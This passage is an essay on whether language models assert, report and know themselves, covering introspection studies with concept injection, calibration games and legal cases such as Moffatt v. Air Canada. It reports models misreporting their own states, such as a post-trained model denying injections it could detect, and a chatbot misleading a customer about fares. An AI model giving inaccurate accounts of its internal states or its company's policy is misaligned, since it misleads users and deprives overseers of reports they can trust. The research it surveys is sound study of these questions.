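Zheng and colleagues also wanted to know how the models reach these judgements. They used the Rational Speech Act framework, in which a listener interprets a sentence by working out what kind of speaker would choose to say it. Suppose Robin says, "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that." She may be in one of four states.

| Robin | Is the skywalk safe? | Her evidence | Her belief | What she is doing | Is her sentence true? | Does it make sense? |
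|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Yes | That it is safe | That it is safe | Asserting | No | No |
| Without a view | Yes | None | None | Asserting | Yes | No |
| Uneasy | Yes | That it is safe | That it isn't | Asserting | Yes | Yes |
| Reading | No | That it isn't | That it isn't | Reading out "The skywalk is safe" | No | Yes |

Robin has seen the skywalk's inspection results, but the glass floor still looks to her as though it will give way. She can sensibly say that the skywalk is safe and admit that she can't bring herself to believe it.

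A listener who goes only by literal meaning gets two of the four states wrong. The sentence is literally true of the Robin without a view and of the uneasy Robin, so the listener gives each a probability of one half. But the sentence is absurd when Robin has no view, which is Moore's own case. The listener also wrongly rules out the Robin who is reading, for whom the sentence is fine.

To improve on this, the listener has to think about what Robin would choose to say. She has four options: that the skywalk is safe, that it isn't, that she doesn't know whether it is, and the Moorean sentence. The probability that she says u in state s is

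S(u | s) ∝ A(s, u) / N(u)

where A(s, u) is 1 if she may say u in that state and 0 if she may not, and N(u) is the number of states in which u is true. Dividing by N(u) favours informative sentences.

Letting Robin say anything true does not improve the result. The Robin without a view can say that the skywalk is safe (true in three states), that she doesn't know (true in two) or the Moorean sentence (also true in two). Each option is weighted by one over the number of states in which it is true, giving 1/3, 1/2 and 1/2, so she says the Moorean sentence 37.5 per cent of the time. The Robin who is reading never says it, because it is false in her case.

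Rules for speech acts correct both mistakes by changing A. Reading aloud requires only that Robin say what is printed, so the reader may say "The skywalk is safe" (weight 1/3) or the Moorean sentence (weight 1/2), which gives probabilities of 40 and 60 per cent. If speakers may assert only what they have justification for, the Robin without a view may not say that the skywalk is safe, and so may not say the Moorean sentence. The uneasy Robin still may, because Robin's evidence supports the first half and Robin's hesitation supports the second. The listener is correctly left with two possibilities, the uneasy Robin and the reader.

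Under a rule that lets Robin assert only what she believes, the uneasy Robin can't say the sentence either, and the listener wrongly concludes that Robin must be reading.

### Whether models reason this way

The researchers then had each model play both speaker and listener, using 12 more detailed states and 50 of the propositions. As speaker, the model rated how likely Robin was to say each sentence in each state. As listener, it rated how likely she was to be in each state, given what she had said. If a model interprets the Moorean sentence by thinking about speakers, then as listener it should consider only states in which, as speaker, it rated Robin likely to say that sentence.

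Most models answered differently as speakers and as listeners. As speakers, the Qwen, Gemma and Haiku models mostly followed the rule about belief, so in their answers the uneasy Robin would say that the skywalk isn't safe. Nearly all of them ruled out the Moorean sentence for her. As listeners, most of the same models gave answers that allowed that she might well have said that sentence. Without reasoning, the models accepted as listeners between 2 and 34 per cent of the states they had ruled out as speakers, depending on the family. Reasoning raised this to between 27 and 58 per cent.

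Zheng and colleagues also went through 1,741 of the models' written chains of reasoning. About half of them named Moore's paradox, and none worked from Robin's evidence and belief to what she could assert. The researchers conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers. (They accept that written reasoning may not show how a model really reached its answer.)

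That conclusion fits the evidence, but people might not do much better. Many people can tell that a Moorean sentence is absurd but can't say which speakers could sensibly use it.

A bigger limitation is that every question was about Robin, a fictional woman. Even the "speaker" ratings were guesses about what she would say, so no model was asked about its own beliefs. The study is relevant to assertion because, on Reiland's norm account, an asserter has to grasp the rule of assertion, and these models plainly distinguish asserting from reading aloud. But Reiland also requires an asserter to accept the rule, and the study doesn't show that the models do.

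### Planting a thought

To test whether a model knows something about itself, researchers need to know the right answer without relying on what the model says. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) did this by planting the state he asked about. He recorded a model's internal activity just before it answered "Tell me about bread", subtracted the average for other words, and treated the difference as the model's representation of bread. In an unrelated conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts, then added this representation to its activity. He asked, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

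Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time at the best layer and strength. It gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. It detected the injection before writing anything about the concept, so it can't have inferred the injection from its own output.

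How far to trust such a model's positive answers depends on how common injections are. A model that gives no false alarms in 100 trials could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. At least 87 per cent of its positive answers (20 out of 23) are right if half of all conversations contain an injection, but as few as 6 per cent might be if only one in a hundred does. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without mentioning injections, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed one.

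Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognise its own words. He put an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that word. Usually the model said it was an accident. When he also planted the concept of bread in the model's internal activity before that reply, Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had meant to, and it made up a reason. The model was apparently checking the word against a record of what it had been about to say. Both claiming and relaying require a speaker to know whose words she is using. The experiment shows that a model can have some of this knowledge, and that changing the record can make it accept an inserted word as its own.

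### Replications and apples

Lindsey worked on Anthropic's models, which outsiders can't inspect. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two of the largest open models, using 821 concepts. Both models detected injections, and neither reported one when nothing had been injected. But they often misidentified the concept, and three quarters of Qwen3-235B's wrong answers were "apple", whichever concept the researchers had injected.

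Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is odd without detecting what it is. On this view, a model that says "I detect a thought about apples" when the concept was "justice" has correctly reported an intrusion but made up its content. However, a general readiness to say yes explains some of Qwen's answers. In 29 per cent of trials at one setting, Qwen with an injected concept also said that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it said that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts more often than either, so this readiness does not explain all of its answers.

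*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) also found detection in open models, at rates that varied greatly with training and prompting.

| Study | Model | Injections detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About 20% (detected and named) | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
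| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 0.3% | – |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, after reading that AI introspection is possible | 39.9% | 0.6 points higher than before |

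### Passing the test without looking inward

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that none of this establishes introspection in a strong sense. For that, they say, the model must use information about its internal states that nobody could get from the input alone, and it must represent those states as its own rather than merely be affected by them.

Some well-known tests fail the first requirement. In one, researchers label sentences according to a model's internal activity, show the model some labelled examples and ask it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier did at least as well using only the words, before the network had processed them. When they made the labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the more common label. In another test, researchers ask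 a model how strongly it holds to a remembered fact when the text it is given contradicts that fact. Llama 3 70B chose the right category out of three 46 per cent of the time. A classifier given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", and no sign of a conflict was right 50 per cent of the time.

Injection tests meet the first requirement because the text stays the same. To see what the models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection but a prompt such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections too. They still couldn't distinguish injections from manipulated prompts when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer. The models seem to detect that something is unusual, but not that somebody has altered their activity.

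This is less damaging than it sounds, because the prompt presumably also changes the model's internal state. The model may therefore be right that its state is unusual and wrong only about the cause. Someone who blames an exam for jitters caused by coffee has still reported the jitters correctly. Singh and colleagues accept that a genuine inner monitor might not identify where a state came from. But they point out that a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number got too large. Its reports would be very accurate, but it would have no more knowledge of itself than the sensor display has of the barrier.

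A report about oneself therefore has to meet the same two conditions as a report about a bridge. The state being reported has to produce the words, and the speaker has to have some grasp of what they mean. Injection experiments are good evidence that the state sometimes produces the words, but they don't show how well a model understands the word "thought".

### Later results

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, designed a task to meet several of these objections. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and the model had to name the place or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own output as a clue. Gemma 3 12B named the right place in 66 per cent of trials on average, Qwen3 4B in 54 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B in 44 per cent. Guessing among the places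 would give 10 per cent. But the results were fragile. With one shuffled set of labels, Llama named a place in 87 per cent of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues also found some of the components responsible. One small group affects whether the model reports a change, and another affects which place it names. When they redirected the second group towards a different place, the model most often named that place. In their view, detecting an anomaly counts as introspection, rather than an alternative to it, if the report depends on the internal change and isn't a direct translation of it into words.

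A model may not need much self-knowledge to identify where an injection was made, though. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered OLMo 3 32B's internal processing of one of nine sentences and trained a simple probe to identify which one. The probe was right 37 per cent of the time even in a network with random weights, where chance is 11 per cent. Early in pretraining, the probe reached 98 per cent while the model's own answers were still at chance. The finished base model answered correctly in 90 per cent of trials. An injection evidently leaves a trace that is very easy to detect, so a model that learns to detect it may still have no access to subtler things, such as why it gave a particular answer.

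Other models fail to report changes to their internal activity, even when probes can detect them. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers scored an AUROC of 0.5007, which is almost exactly chance. Probes detected whether he had intervened with 75 and 96 per cent accuracy in the two models for which he reports this. Zou and colleagues tested models that were no larger, but they chose the concepts, layer and strength at which each model did best, which probably explains part of the difference in results. Answers to yes-or-no questions are also harder to interpret in small models. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, argue that injections can push such models towards "yes" on any question, including whether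 people can breathe underwater without equipment.

### Knowing when one is likely to be right

A speaker is well calibrated if she is correct about 80 per cent of the time when she says she is 80 per cent sure. Someone who knows only that she gets 60 per cent of quiz questions right could be perfectly calibrated by saying "60 per cent" every time, but this wouldn't help anyone decide which of her answers to trust. Her confidence would help only if it were higher when she is right than when she is wrong.

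A LessWrong post, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, tests self-knowledge without asking models to describe themselves. In its Delegate Game, a model can answer each question or hand it to a teammate, and the goal is to maximise the team's correct answers. A model that can predict which questions it would get wrong can hand those over. Eight of 11 models gained from doing so on hard multiple-choice reasoning questions, but only two did on short factual ones.

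The post also scores how well each model's choices matched which questions it could answer correctly. A score of 0 means no relation, and 1 means that the model handed over all the questions it would have got wrong and no others. The best score was 0.32. A model that could answer 50 out of 100 questions correctly would get this score if it chose to answer 33 of those 50 and 17 of the rest. Some of this match may come from surface cues such as the length of the question, which an outsider could use too. The models included GPT-4.1, Grok-3 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are now well out of date. Larger or more recent models did better.

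The source of the knowledge matters little for reporting or claiming. If a chatbot without a traffic feed outputs "I think the bridge is closed, but I could easily be wrong", the warning is just as useful to a driver if the chatbot gave it because questions about today's traffic are always hard for it. A past record satisfies even Sellars's requirement. Calibration matters more for claims, because an overconfident claimant undertakes to defend things she can't. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were overconfident in the game and kept too many questions, while Grok-3 handed over too many.

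A model's stated confidence can also carry information that its answer leaves out. When Ferrara asked Qwen2.5 7B whether its activity had changed, it gave the same answer every time, but its stated confidence tended to be lower when he had intervened (AUROC 0.647). A user might therefore learn more by asking how sure the model is than by asking whether its answer is right.

### Predicting one's own answers

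People usually know roughly how they would answer a question. A model may need to know this about itself to take back a claim. For example, a driver might complain in a new conversation about what the model told him yesterday without saying what it was.

The same LessWrong post tests something similar in its Second Chance Game. The researchers show a model a question it has answered before, say that its answer was wrong and ask for a different one, without showing it the old answer. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Newer models changed their answers more often in this game than when told only that their response had been lost. But the explanation may be simpler, because Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 became less certain in general, which would produce more changes even if they couldn't work out their earlier answers.

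A stricter test is whether a model predicts its own answers better than another model can. Researchers train both on the same record of the first model's behaviour. If the first model still predicts better, it presumably has some information that the record lacks. Binder and colleagues found such an advantage in 2024. However, as Singh and colleagues note, a model could gain this advantage by working through the question and predicting the answer it reaches, which is how Shoemaker's George answers questions about his beliefs.

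More recent results are mostly negative.

- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether changes to a prompt would change an answer. Both improved a great deal, but each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did.
- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that saw the exact test questions still predicted their own behaviour poorly, with an average correlation of 0.24. Given only a record of their past behaviour they managed 0.19, and Claude Sonnet 4 managed 0.28 from the same record.
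- According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models' judgements about whether sentences are grammatical match their own internal probabilities no better than they match those of other models.
- Models can sometimes say how randomly they are choosing their tokens. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that they go by the style of the text they have just written, and that another model can do the same.

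The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable.

These findings bear mainly on statements such as "I tend to be cautious" or "I'd have said the same if you hadn't objected". A driver would want to know whether the second is true so that he can decide how much weight to give the chatbot's concession. At present he would do better to ask again in a new conversation without objecting. A chatbot that answers from a record of its past behaviour can still report what the record shows, but it is in the same position as an outsider who has read the record, and may be in a worse one.

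### What training does to self-reports

Lindsey gives a simple example of a true self-description that isn't evidence of self-knowledge. A model may say that it is a transformer-based language model because its developers trained it to, without having consulted anything about its own structure. The general point concerns a ratio:

P(the model says it | it is true) / P(the model says it | it is false)

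If training makes a model say that a problem interests it, or that it has no inner states, whether or not this is true, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. The remark then gives the user almost no evidence for or against what it says.

In the injection experiments, both positive and negative answers were sometimes uninformative. In Macar and colleagues' study, the base version of Gemma 3 27B answered that it detected an injection about 40 per cent of the time, whether or not there was one. After post-training, the false alarms stopped, but the model missed nearly nine injections in ten. When the researchers removed its learned tendency to refuse, it caught most of the injections and raised few false alarms, so it had been denying injections it could detect. In Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' study, a document arguing that AI introspection is possible had a similar effect. False alarms hardly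 rose, which shows that the increase in positive answers was not merely due to suggestion.

Training can also make self-reports more informative if it rewards a model for saying that it is in a state only when it is. Ferrara trained a model to report his interventions, and it then correctly classified 100 trials with new interventions and 100 without. Children presumably learn to say "My tummy hurts" in a similar way, from adults who can see that something is wrong. Such success shows only that the trained model can report these interventions. The model may not have been able to report them before training, and it may still be unable to report anything else. This kind of training also requires trainers who can check whether the model is in the state, as they can when they have caused it.

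A model's failure to report an internal state also doesn't show that the state is absent. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes injecting what it calls a pain state into language models. The state can change what a model does, a probe can still read it at the point where the answer forms, and the model can learn to name it without error. Yet models not trained to name it almost never reported it more often than comparable injections, and in the one exception the difference was only 2.2 percentage points. If someone asks such a model whether anything is wrong and it says no, its answer isn't a report on its state, because it would have said no either way.

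## Proxy speech, make-believe and partial assertion

Language models can do part of what asserting, reporting and claiming require, and people often talk to chatbots as if they could do all of it. Three accounts might explain this without granting that chatbots fully assert anything: a person or company speaks through the chatbot, users pretend that it speaks, or it partly asserts things, as small children do.

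Air Canada's chatbot provides a real case for these accounts to explain. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a death in the family. Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, recount that the website's chatbot said customers could apply for the cheaper bereavement fare before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund six days later. The airline refused because its policy didn't allow refunds after travel. According to Business Law Today, the airline later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the right page, and said it had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot.

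### Speaking for someone else

The proxy account goes back to Nickel's *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), in which Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy flour, but she doesn't have to handle every kind of conversation. If anyone asks why they bought whole wheat flour, Bart has to answer.

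Nickel thinks that some machines can contribute as Lisa does. A thermometer can't, because its designer knows what it will show at any temperature. Google Maps comes closer, because it can give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. The content of those directions therefore comes from the machine. Their force may not come from it, because Nickel finds it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise. Responsibility lies with a person, a company or nobody. If it lies with a company, the company speaks through the machine.

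This also suggests an answer to Bernard Williams, who thought that a machine couldn't be insincere. Suppose a coffee chain pays a navigation system's engineers to make it send drivers past the chain's shops and call the route the fastest. The directions are then false by design rather than through a malfunction. Nickel counts this as a kind of insincerity, though the chain and the engineers are plainly the ones deceiving drivers.

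In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) set stricter conditions. They start with a Missouri tax official who writes to tell someone she still owes $198. The state has already committed itself to demanding tax at a certain rate, and the official only applies this commitment to one taxpayer. So the letter can be a statement, a warning and a request on the state's behalf, even if the official has none of the layered intentions that Grice required.

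Green and Michel then imagine two systems for policing a German motorway. Traffic I photographs a car doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80, and posts the driver a demand for 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts anything, because it has goals only in the sense that an automated till does. RobotCop patrols the hard shoulder, stops drivers, asks why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. Green and Michel think it can assert things as the police department's proxy, because the best explanation of what it does attributes beliefs and objectives to it. They claim only that such a machine is technologically possible, and knew of none when they wrote.

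Arora's version covers many more machines. According to Williams and Bayne, it counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. That makes it less useful for explaining why chatbots seem like speakers, since a talking clock doesn't seem like one.

Moffatt's case is awkward for Green and Michel's account, on which a proxy speaks for its principal as long as it keeps to the principal's commitments. Air Canada wasn't committed to refunding anyone after a flight, so the chatbot would have stopped being the airline's proxy when it misled Moffatt. One could reply that the airline committed itself to whatever the chatbot said about fares by putting it on its website. This result is more natural, but it means that a company can assert things that contradict its own policy and that nobody at the company has ever thought.

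### When there is no principal

Air Canada is an obvious candidate for the principal, but Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no principal. Bart wants flour and the police want to enforce the speed limit, but nobody at the company that makes the chatbot has a view on whether a particular bridge is closed, and the driver who asks doesn't know either. The proxy account therefore works only where some person or organisation has endorsed in advance what the chatbot will say.

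A user can also become the principal afterwards, by reading a letter that a chatbot drafted and signing it. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren't Speech, Who Has to Prove They're Human?*, calls this adoption, meaning that someone knowingly puts the words forward as her own. Branum also gives a harder example. A campaign volunteer tells an agent to promote a candidate, and weeks later it is still drafting and posting its own advocacy. The volunteer wanted something like this said, but she never saw the posts. It seems fair to hold her responsible for starting the agent, but strange to say that she asserted every sentence it wrote. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, warn that using AI may lead to people being held responsible for claims they haven't asserted.

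Williams and Bayne also take a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn's *AI assertion*. Someone who reads out a minister's prepared statement asserts nothing herself. A spokeswoman with some freedom to interpret the minister asserts that what she says is the minister's view, and people can blame her if it isn't. A chatbot that composes its answers looks more like the spokeswoman. But a spokeswoman needs understanding, beliefs and some sense of her audience, and the proxy account was supposed to avoid the question of whether chatbots have these.

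The dilemma is a problem for anyone who hopes to avoid that question completely, but less of a problem for Green and Michel. They accept that RobotCop needs states that function like beliefs and objectives, and argue only that it doesn't need Grice's intentions. Some current models may meet that lower standard, given the evidence that they represent some things as true and others as false. But if they do, the police department explains less than the word "proxy" suggests, because RobotCop's own abilities distinguish it from Traffic I.

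### What courts have decided

In 2013 Nickel imagined an airline that argued it wasn't bound by agreements its ticket-selling program had made after missing a price rise. Air Canada went further and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In the passage Low (2024) quotes in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, the tribunal calls this "a remarkable submission" and says that the chatbot is still just part of the airline's website.

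Moffatt won his claim for negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, he had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its representation "through the chatbot" was untrue or misleading, that it made the representation negligently, and that he relied on it and lost money. Thompson (2024) reports damages of $650.88 in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

The phrase "through the chatbot" suggests the proxy account, but the comparison with the rest of the website does not, because a badly written web page could have misled Moffatt in the same way and nobody would treat the page as a speaker. The chatbot may have been much simpler than today's, since the conversation took place less than three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, but the test for misrepresentation doesn't depend on how it worked.

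A German court has since used stronger language. On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for AI Overviews, the summaries Google puts above search results, that had connected two publishers to scams. According to Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, these connections appeared in none of the sources the summaries cited, and the court called them "the defendant's own statements". The court rejected Google's argument that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. Google is contesting the ruling (MediaPost, *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*, 2026).

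Both rulings settle who has to compensate people for a chatbot's errors, at least when the company offers the chatbot to the public as a source of information. They don't settle whether the company asserted the falsehood or only put into use a machine that produced it. A court can attribute a statement to a company without finding that anyone there decided to make it, and people can be liable for harm they didn't do themselves, as dog owners may be when their dog bites someone.

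American lawyers disagree about whether chatbot outputs are anyone's speech, which matters because the First Amendment limits how far governments may regulate speech. Branum describes several positions. Peter Salib argues that the outputs are not anyone's protected speech, including the model's, the developer's or the user's. Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy point out that no person knows what a model will output as it produces the text. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that models lack any intention to communicate. But Benjamin Wittes thinks that existing doctrine already protects the outputs.

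*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was a suit over the death of a 14-year-old who had spent months talking to an AI character. As Branum recounts, Judge Anne Conway declined at an early stage to rule that the character's words were speech, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive them. The parties settled in January 2026, leaving open whether the words were speech. Branum thinks courts should ask whose rights a given law would burden, which they can do without deciding whether a machine or anyone else spoke.

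American courts may eventually decide that chatbot output is speech, but that would not settle the philosophical question of who asserted it. People may have a right to read a text that nobody asserted, and fraudsters assert things they have no right to assert.

Activist Robby Starbuck's libel suit against Google comes closer to the philosophical question. Google failed to have the case dismissed in July 2026, as Claims Journal reported in *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Someone in Starbuck's position normally has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses his theory for proving this, which treats the chatbot's statements about Google as evidence against the company. If the chatbot speaks for Google, then Google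 has confessed, although nobody there made the confession. If it speaks for itself, it needs some basis for what it says about Google, such as access to the company's records. Without one, its output is no better as evidence than ChatGPT's confession to Guinzburg.

### A game with the text

In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) denies that anybody asserts anything when a chatbot answers. He accepts the arguments that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless. But he wants to explain why people treat the outputs as meaningful, and how someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso can learn that it is Ouagadougou.

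His explanation comes from Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe. For Walton, something is fictional if people are supposed to imagine it in some game. When children decide that the floor is lava, the real floor is a prop because it determines where they have to imagine lava. An object can be a prop even if nobody made it for that purpose, as when an actor stabs Caesar with a banana. Walton also thought that if cracks in a rock happened to spell out a story about three bears, people could read and enjoy it.

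According to Mallory, a chatbot's text is a prop in a game of make-believe in which a fictional character wrote it. He applies this to ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which played a psychotherapist called DOCTOR by repeating what people typed and asking simple questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Weizenbaum concluded that even simple programs could cause delusional thinking in normal people. Mallory doubts this. If the secretary had believed that DOCTOR was a person, she would presumably have worried about switching the computer off at night. She was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies, and she may just have wanted privacy while she typed about her personal life.

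A game of make-believe can give people knowledge when they play it to learn something about the prop or the world. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot imagines a boot and learns where to find the town. In Mallory's view, a person who uses a calculator likewise pretends to ask it a question and get an answer. The pretence lets her interpret the display, and she comes to know the sum because the display reliably matches correct arithmetic. A Ouija board can support just as good a game, but nothing connects its messages to the facts, so players don't gain knowledge from them.

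Mallory also has to explain what people say outside the game. "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on his view. He suggests that hearers can set aside the false assumption that Siri says things and keep the part that answers their question, the film's start time.

The assumption that the chatbot told Moffatt something is harder to set aside when he complains that it told him he had 90 days to apply, because the tribunal wanted to know what the chatbot had told him, not how long customers have to apply. Without that assumption, his complaint is roughly that the screen showed words that would have meant he had 90 days if an employee had written them. That wording is clumsy, but it would still support a complaint.

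It is also doubtful that Moffatt was pretending. Mallory argues that people either believe they are dealing with an agent, which would be mass delusion, or make-believe that they are. But a passenger reading a departure board takes the words as information from the airport, without believing or imagining that the board is speaking. Moffatt may likewise have taken the chatbot's answer as information from the airline.

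### Chatbots and calculators

Williams and Bayne object that Mallory treats chatbots as no different from calculators except in how convincing they are as props. They think language models are closer to human speakers than calculators are, in substance as well as appearance. Mallory anticipated this objection and argues that characters in modern computer games have expressive faces and deeper motives than Pac-Man but aren't any more real.

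Behaviour alone doesn't decide between these accounts. Unlike a calculator, a chatbot can switch from stating facts to telling a story, and can defend an answer when someone questions it. But Mallory can say that "Here is a story" is a cue for the user to imagine a storyteller, and that the defence is also part of the make-believe.

Evidence from inside the network is more difficult for Mallory. He accepts that networks may represent things but says that this gives no meaning to their text, just as a parrot's brain has representations although its words mean nothing. But a parrot's representations have little to do with what its words are about, while a language model's sometimes have a lot to do with it. Marks and Tegmark, for example, made two models treat false statements as true by changing the internal state that tracked truth. Chatbots therefore differ from calculators in a way that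 doesn't depend on anyone's imagination. This doesn't prove that chatbots assert things, and Mallory says that his theory is only about the chatbots of his time, but it does show that chatbots have done more since ELIZA than become better props for make-believe.

The comparison with calculators is also questionable. A calculator's designers chose which pattern of lit segments would stand for 2, so the display arguably has a literal meaning, like the marks on a ruler, and users don't need to pretend anything. If a machine's output can be meaningful without anyone asserting it, the same may be true of chatbots, as Stone and Stojnić hold. Mallory would then lose his main reason for appealing to pretence.

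### Learning to assert

Williams and Bayne base their own account on how children learn to speak. An infant who can take a few hesitant steps is neither a walker nor a non-walker. Similarly, a toddler who says "book!" seems to be asking for a story, and one who says "zoo!" seems to be on the way to telling people about her day. Children gradually get better at understanding words and following what other people think, and they start to respond to correction. Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello found in 2009 that young children already have a "rudimentary grasp" of the norms of assertion. Williams and Bayne call the stage before full assertion proto-assertion. A proto-asserter has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only in a limited form.

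Williams and Bayne argue that the objections to chatbot assertion are better evidence that chatbots partly have these features than that they lack them. They don't say that chatbots resemble toddlers. A chatbot's behaviour fits the norms of assertion much better than a toddler's does, for example, but they think it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

Unlike the other two, this account has the advantage of covering children. A toddler who says "zoo!" isn't speaking on her father's behalf, and he doesn't have to pretend that she is speaking.

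Green and Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. Nickel wrote that machines satisfy his conditions for being an original source of speech "to a substantial degree". Green and Michel reply that this leaves open whether machines perform speech acts, because promising, asserting and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions", just as someone either owes money on a bet or doesn't.

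Both sides may be right, because the ability to assert can come in degrees even if assertions don't. A learner driver can only partly drive, but she either stops at a red light or goes through it. Children learn to assert gradually, so there may be no particular day on which they become able to do it, but that doesn't show that a child's "zoo!" is only partly an assertion.

Whether a single utterance can be a partial assertion depends on what assertion is. If assertion requires commitment, there is some room for degrees, since parents hold a seven-year-old to some of what she says and excuse the rest. If it requires only that a sentence has the function of informing people, the one-word utterance "zoo!" may already be a complete assertion. On Marsili's pluralist view, such utterances may instead satisfy one conception of assertion and not another.

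### From thermometers to full speakers

A thermometer that recalibrates itself after complaints is a problem for any account on which a few features are enough to make something a proto-asserter. It has the function of informing people, they keep track of its accuracy, and it responds to their feedback, so it meets the letter of the definition.

Williams and Bayne reply that the thermometer lacks most of the other features, such as understanding, belief and the ability to defend a reading. This is a good reason to rank it far below a child, but not to exclude it. They could exclude it by requiring every proto-asserter to have at least some understanding of its words. The toddler would meet this requirement and the parrot wouldn't. The requirement wouldn't be arbitrary, because nobody can defend a sentence they don't understand at all.

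In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Boaz Miller use the term "quasi-testimony" for machine outputs that resemble testimony and conform to similar norms. According to Williams and Bayne, this includes the outputs of simple devices, such as loudspeaker announcements and the time stamps on photographs. Freiman and Miller also list differences between people and machines, including that machine assertions are never playful and that computers can't easily switch to contexts nobody programmed them for. Neither difference holds for current chatbots, which gives some support to the idea that machines have moved along a scale.

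It is less clear what would make a machine a full asserter. Some of what chatbots lack is technical: training might teach a chatbot to give way only to good objections, a lasting memory would let it answer later for what it has said, and access to records would give it grounds for reports. But a speaker also needs other people who hold her to what she says, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view she needs something to lose. Children acquire all this more or less together, because adults expect more of them as they become able to do more. A machine might acquire the abilities without the accountability. It would then be a permanent proto-asserter for anyone who thinks that assertion requires accountability, and already a full asserter for anyone who doesn't. Williams and Bayne don't say how much weight each feature has, so their account doesn't settle which verdict is right.

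### The refund again

The three accounts describe Air Canada's wrong answer quite differently.

| | Proxy speech | Make-believe | Partial assertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asserting | The airline asserts that Moffatt has 90 days, provided that it authorised such answers | Nobody asserts it, though Moffatt imagines that someone does | The chatbot partly asserts it, if it is advanced enough |
| Reporting | The airline reports its policy only if the answer came from its records | Nobody reports it, but a reliable system could still give him knowledge of the policy | The chatbot partly reports it, if the policy page shaped the answer |
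| Testifying | The airline gives him its word | Nobody does, except in the game | The chatbot tells him something, but gives no real assurance |
| Claiming | The airline claims it, and has to defend it or take it back | Nobody claims it unless the airline adopts the words | The chatbot can go through the motions of defending it, but may not be answerable for it |

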